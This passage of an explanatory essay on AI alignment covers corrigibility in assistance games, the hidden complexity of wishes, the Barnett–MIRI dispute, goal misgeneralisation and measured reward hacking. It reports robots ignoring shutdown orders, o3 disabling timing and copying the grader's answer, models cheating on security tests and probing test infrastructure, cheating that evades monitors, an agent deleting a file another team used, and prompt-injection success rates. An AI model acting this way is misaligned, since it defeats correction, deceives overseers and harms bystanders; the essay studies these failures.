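Carey (2017) applied this objection to the off switch in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and advises the robot. In one run out of ten, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but it now believes the risky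 action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no advice can change its choice.

In half of the faulty runs θ is 1, so 5% of all runs end in a loss of 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no run can earn more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. A shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty robot believes that continuing is better for either value of θ and so can only interpret an order to stop as one of the human's occasional mistakes.

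Carey chose the error rate and the losses to illustrate the argument, so they don't indicate how often real systems would fail, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* defers because it believes the human has information that would change its decision. It may lack this reason to defer when its reasoning is faulty, which is when a shutdown button is most needed.

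### When the model of the speaker is wrong

The robot can also have the true goal on its list and misjudge how people choose their words. Suppose it reasons that anyone who wanted only the dishes removed would have said "clear the dishes", and would say "clear the table" just once in 200 times. Someone who wanted everything removed would always say "clear the table". The odds that the person meant everything become

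(0.3 × 1) / (0.7 × 0.005) ≈ 86,

or nearly 99%. Clearing everything now seems to be worth 0.87, more than the 0.8 for asking, so the robot goes ahead. If the person was speaking casually and would have used the same words either way, the true expected value is still −6.7. With a milder assumption, that someone who wanted only the dishes would say "clear the table" one time in ten, the probability of "everything" rises to about 81% and the robot still asks. The high cost of a mistake protects it against moderate errors in its model of the speaker, but not against extreme ones.

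Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is literal, and just pursues the goal, or pedagogic, and chooses actions that will teach the robot as much as possible. They proved that a robot that assumes literal behaviour loses less when its assumption is wrong, and their experiments with human data supported this.

A robot that makes the literal assumption learns less from people who are trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal for two goals, a robot that assumes the person is simply acting optimally may never become sure which goal is the true one. For example, suppose the action is the only best one for the true goal and one of two equally good ones for the other. A robot that starts with even odds will end up only two-thirds confident in the true goal.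 At the dinner table, the robot would then ask another question, which is usually better than confidently making a mistake.

### Replies to the objection

A robot can check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person is doing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that does this when people demonstrate a task or push the arm to correct it. If even the best hypothesis fits the person's behaviour poorly, the arm learns less from it. KnowNo's option "not listed here" has a similar purpose. With it, the robot at the table could learn about the shelf if the language model gave the option enough probability to pass the test.

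Carey gives a case that defeats such checks. Suppose a robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good one, predicts every choice correctly and concludes that its model is excellent. Then it takes over and performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey proposes making shutdown independent of the robot's beliefs. If a simple mechanism always obeys the stop command, the human in Carey's game can recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 in the 90% of runs without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, a faulty robot will do so, which changes the result. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working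 correctly. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it would have earned without shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts.

Carey therefore asks for a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove or evade it, even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Carey thought this was feasible within the CIRL framework but did not build it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a step in this direction with an assistance game in which the shutdown command works as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. A sign error in the task's reward would then not change the value of obeying the command, though an error in the part that represents the command could still disable the emergency stop.

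## Whether understanding instructions solves the specification problem

The robots in assistance games try to work out what a person wants because their designers gave them that aim. Alignment theory, the study of how to make capable AI systems pursue what people intend, contains an older dispute about whether the difficulty lies in telling a machine what people want or in making the machine act on it. The dispute revived in 2023, after language models had begun to interpret most instructions much as people mean them.

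### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that may reset time, with a probability that depends on what has just happened. If P(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome o, and r(o) is the chance of a reset after it, the pump changes the probability to

P′(o) ∝ P(o) × (1 − r(o)).

If the chance of a reset is 99% after a fair coin lands heads and 1% after it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

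The user's mother is inside a burning building. The pump does not accept English, so the user gives it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

The formula explains this result. Suppose a neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying her out, but moves her such a short distance that the chance of avoiding a reset is 1 in a billion. Suppose an explosion has only a 1 in a million chance of happening, but throws her so far that the chance of avoiding a reset is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances gives 10⁻¹² for the rescue and 10⁻⁹ for the explosion, so the explosion becomes 1,000 times as likely as the rescue.

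If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a Regret Button, and pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset. This makes futures in which the user cannot press the button more likely, and a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it.

Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The user wants the mother alive, but also healthy and not traumatised, and would accept some harm to others but not all. A safe wish would have to capture every such judgement, and a program that did so would be long, though finite.

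The pump has no capacity for understanding, so it cannot misinterpret its user. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay concerns what a superintelligence would have to want, and was never about what it could predict. Others applied the story more broadly. *Value is complex and fragile* (2012) retells it as a lesson about advanced AI, and says that a mind that did not evolve with humans "wouldn't know what not to do".

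### Perverse instantiation

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a related failure, in which a superintelligent system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote it. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness, it might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

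Bostrom's system may know that its programmers intended something else. But its goal is the one in its code, so their intentions matter to it only when they affect that goal. It might study those intentions to seem cooperative until nobody could stop it. Better understanding would make such a system more capable without making it safer.

The claim is therefore that the machine would not care. This assumes that people build AI by writing a goal first, and that a system that later becomes very intelligent pursues exactly that goal.

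### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, questioned whether this picture had held up. The argument was aimed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in particular at Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Barnett does not accuse them of expecting AI to misunderstand people. The argument depends on separating three things:

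- **Understanding.** The system can predict what people would approve of, though it might lie about this or stay silent.
- **Value identification.** People have a function they can consult, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- **Motivation.** The system acts to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett argues that MIRI expected both value identification and motivation to be hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had made good progress on value identification. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and anyone could read them. Developers could soon use such a model's answers as a function that judges whether an outcome is good. Barnett leaves open whether they could make a system care about those judgments.

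Some of the historical evidence is strong. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later granted that Soares and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early. The timing matters because a model that understands people before AI becomes dangerous can help specify goals in time.

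About a year later, Barnett restated the point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, many theorists imagined an AI that would pursue a flawed goal to its logical extreme, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Language models, by contrast, usually do what the user meant. This version is harder to rebut because it is about what the models do, not only what they know.

### The replies from Yudkowsky and Soares

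Yudkowsky replied that nobody at MIRI had doubted a superintelligence's ability to predict human judgements. A system can predict something without preferring it, and the complexity of human values makes it harder to get them into the system's preferences. He compared good prediction to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help, but not with the main problem. In a comment that Barnett quotes, Soares says an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing people, "but the hard bit is in making it care".

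MIRI's 2017 research agenda had already drawn an analogy with natural selection, which "intended" sex for reproduction. People who learn this do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that shaped them but feel no pull to serve its purpose.

Another reply is that goals relying on a model's judgment can be easy to write without being safe. A programmer can write "do what GPT-4 rates as good", but "do what a stranger on the telephone says is good" is just as short, and few people would entrust the future to it. An agent trying to get high ratings might also find it easier to deceive or manipulate the rater than to do good.

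The record partly supports both sides. Bostrom and the 2017 agenda plainly state that understanding instructions would not be enough. But the talk about the broom presents an incomplete objective as a serious danger in its own right, so it is fair to count progress on that problem as good news.

### What they disagree about beyond the history

Barnett's side sees little reason to say that a language model only predicts human preferences and does not have them. A model that gives the answer a helpful assistant would give has helped the user. If training makes a model flatter users less, that is some evidence that developers can shape its motives. Critics reply that the important question is whether good behaviour would continue in unfamiliar situations, over long tasks and under much stronger optimisation.

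A model that judges plans as well as an ordinary person may be adequate for a chatbot but inadequate for a powerful planner, because searching many plans makes it more likely that the agent chooses one the model wrongly approves. Suppose the model mistakenly gives full marks to one bad plan in 10,000, and one plan in 20,000 deserves them. An agent that proposes a single ordinary plan has a 0.01% chance of proposing a bad one with full marks. An agent that searches a million plans finds about 100 bad plans and 50 good ones with full marks. If it picks among these at random, its plan is bad two times in three, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. Robots that learned from vision-language models' scores exploited errors of this kind.

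They also disagree about how easily training can attach a motive to a concept the system already has. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this is easier than the contraceptive analogy suggests. Natural selection could not make "inclusive genetic fitness" a human motive, because early humans had no such concept. Language models learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean early on, so they already have these concepts when later training shapes their motives. The essay accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

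The disagreement can also be put in terms of description length. Let K(g | W) be the length of the shortest description of a goal g for a system that already has the knowledge W. A full account of human values may be very long, but if W includes a good knowledge of people, K could be small for "what the user means". Yudkowsky's essay doesn't rule this out. But K is also small for "what the grader will accept", and both goals may earn the same reward throughout training.

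Barnett asked for a prediction that could help settle the matter, such as a kind of moral judgement that people can make but models will not manage by 2028. Soares predicted that the next models, if trained only on data up to 1990, would not invent the indirect methods that researchers have since proposed for deciding what superintelligent machines should do, but called this only a tangential test of the relevant ability. The exchange therefore produced no result that both sides would accept as decisive.

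### CoinRun

An experiment with a much simpler agent shows how two goals can fit the same training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin, but in the training levels the coin was always at the far right end.

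When the coin was in a random place, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so this was goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of skill.

The goals "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on all 100,000 training levels, so training on more levels of the same kind could not have told them apart. The researchers also placed the coin at random in a small share p of the training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most a fraction p of the possible reward, yet even p = 2% made the failure much less common. Varied training can therefore help a great deal if someone realises what needs to vary.

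CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. The agent was not reward hacking, because it scored badly once the coin moved, and it did not misread an instruction, because it received none. We can infer little from this about how often the same failure happens in a model that already knows what people mean. The robots that went for a familiar object when asked for another are closer to that case, though some of them may not have connected the words to the objects.

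### Agents that know they are departing from the user's intention

Asking models about their own behaviour gives more direct evidence. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program switched off a step needed for accurate timing, then found the correct answer in the grader's own calculations and returned it. METR then asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

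METR contrasts this with an older agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent knew nothing about boats or races, so it could not have known that its behavior was not what its designers intended. But o3 also lacked this awareness on some other tasks, where it reliably judged its shortcuts to be what the user wanted.

A model's later answer is also weak evidence of what it considered at the time. METR had some better evidence from a pilot project with OpenAI, which ran a classifier over o3's written reasoning for 2,752 earlier requests. People who read the highest-scoring cases confirmed that the reasoning discussed the cheating.

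Asking for honest work made little difference on one task where o3 cheated often. A table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) shows reward hacking in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended, a difference that could easily be chance. When o3 was told that its work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, it still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

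Cheating was much rarer on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the model could read the whole scoring function. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on these tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) complicate the claim that models know when they are cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it in security exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4–14.1% for three GPT-5 models, in 475 runs each. When AISI asked the models about these attempts, they described them as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because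 they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, which is the clearest sign that some cheating was not due to a lack of understanding.

Explicit bans work better on some models than METR's results suggest. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three prompts. The harshest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often under a ban. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Similarly, when the wish in Yudkowsky's essay was patched to rule out the explosion, it led to the fall from the window.

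The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
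| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The score is also based only on what an agent did, so it doesn't separate knowing violations from carelessness. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which could have been either.

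Even so, the range is far too wide to be chance, and it probably has little to do with comprehension, since all of these models can follow complicated instructions. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a model can understand an intention without acting on it. It also gives Barnett's side some encouragement, because existing training methods have produced some models that rarely depart from the user's intention.

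How encouraging a low rate of cheating is depends on what the training changed. METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A low rate could therefore mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it hides cheating better, and it is impossible to tell which from the rates alone.

### Instruction-following as an alignment target

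If instilling good values is hard, developers could aim for the narrower goal of making AI follow instructions. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) expects them to do this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of intellectual work. Herd proposes that an AGI's central goal should be to follow instructions as the user means them, and to check when it is unsure, an approach the post calls "do what I mean and check".

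The main advantage of instruction-following is that people can correct mistakes. A system built to pursue a fixed account of human values has a reason to resist changes to that account, even if the account contains an error. An instruction-follower should accept a new instruction, including an order to shut down for retraining. Users can explain what they mean in as much detail as they like, and the system can ask questions. Herd also thinks instruction-following helps address deception, because people can ask the system to help keep itself aligned as it becomes more capable.

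In an assistance game, a robot obeys only as a means to the person's goals, so Carey's faulty robot ignored the stop command once it had miscalculated those goals. For an instruction-follower, stopping when told to is itself the goal, so the same miscalculation would give it no reason to continue. But training still has to produce that goal, and an agent that instead learned "do what the grader accepts" would behave the same way until what the grader accepted differed from what the person had asked for.

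Someone has to decide who may give a system instructions, because a perfectly obedient one would obey a dictator as readily as anyone else. In the discussion of Herd's 2024 post, one reader expects people to spend money on AI that serves their own goals rather than humanity's. Herd agrees and considers the profit motive a strong reason companies will aim for instruction-following.

The deleted file is a smaller version of the problem. The other team had not instructed the agent, so that team's interests counted only if the agent realised that the user would not want to harm colleagues. Strangers can also slip instructions into the web pages and documents that an agent reads. Faisal reports that such attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL when attackers had 15 attempts. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting these attacks, although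 they cheated more than their main rivals. Following only the right person's instructions and respecting that person's intentions therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

**Conflicting instructions.** A company might tell an agent never to share customer records, while an employee asks it to send a customer's file to a supplier. Ranking people by authority can settle this case, but not conflicts between one person's own instructions. The simplest rule for those is to follow the latest instruction. But if a user says "don't let me change this budget tonight" and then asks for a change at midnight, following the later instruction defeats the purpose of the first. An agent that instead gives priority to finishing an earlier task has a reason to avoid hearing the order to stop.

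**Drift.** Herd acknowledges that it is hard to keep a goal stable in a mind that keeps learning. As a system learns, its idea of what counts as an instruction, or of who its user is, could change without anyone noticing. A milder kind of drift can happen within a single task. In replays of the 2026 security tests, a rule inserted into the transcript stopped Claude Mythos 5 less often after the model had taken a few more turns of its own.

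In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd has become less confident that instruction-following is an easy target and more confident that developers will try it, since it is already their main target in practice. One reader objects that it "feels like an attempt to sidestep" the difficulty of aligning a system to a set of values. To do what a person means, an agent has to know what that person would object to, and this may require much of the knowledge of values that instruction-following was supposed to avoid needing.

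Another reader asks whether people could simply tell a superintelligent instruction-follower to "Take autonomous action to do the right thing." This is close to "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", the one wish Yudkowsky considered safe, and only with a genie that already shared the user's standards. Herd considers instruction-following and value alignment both difficult, but value alignment much harder. Herd would start with instruction-following, because smarter-than-human systems that follow instructions could then help people with value alignment.
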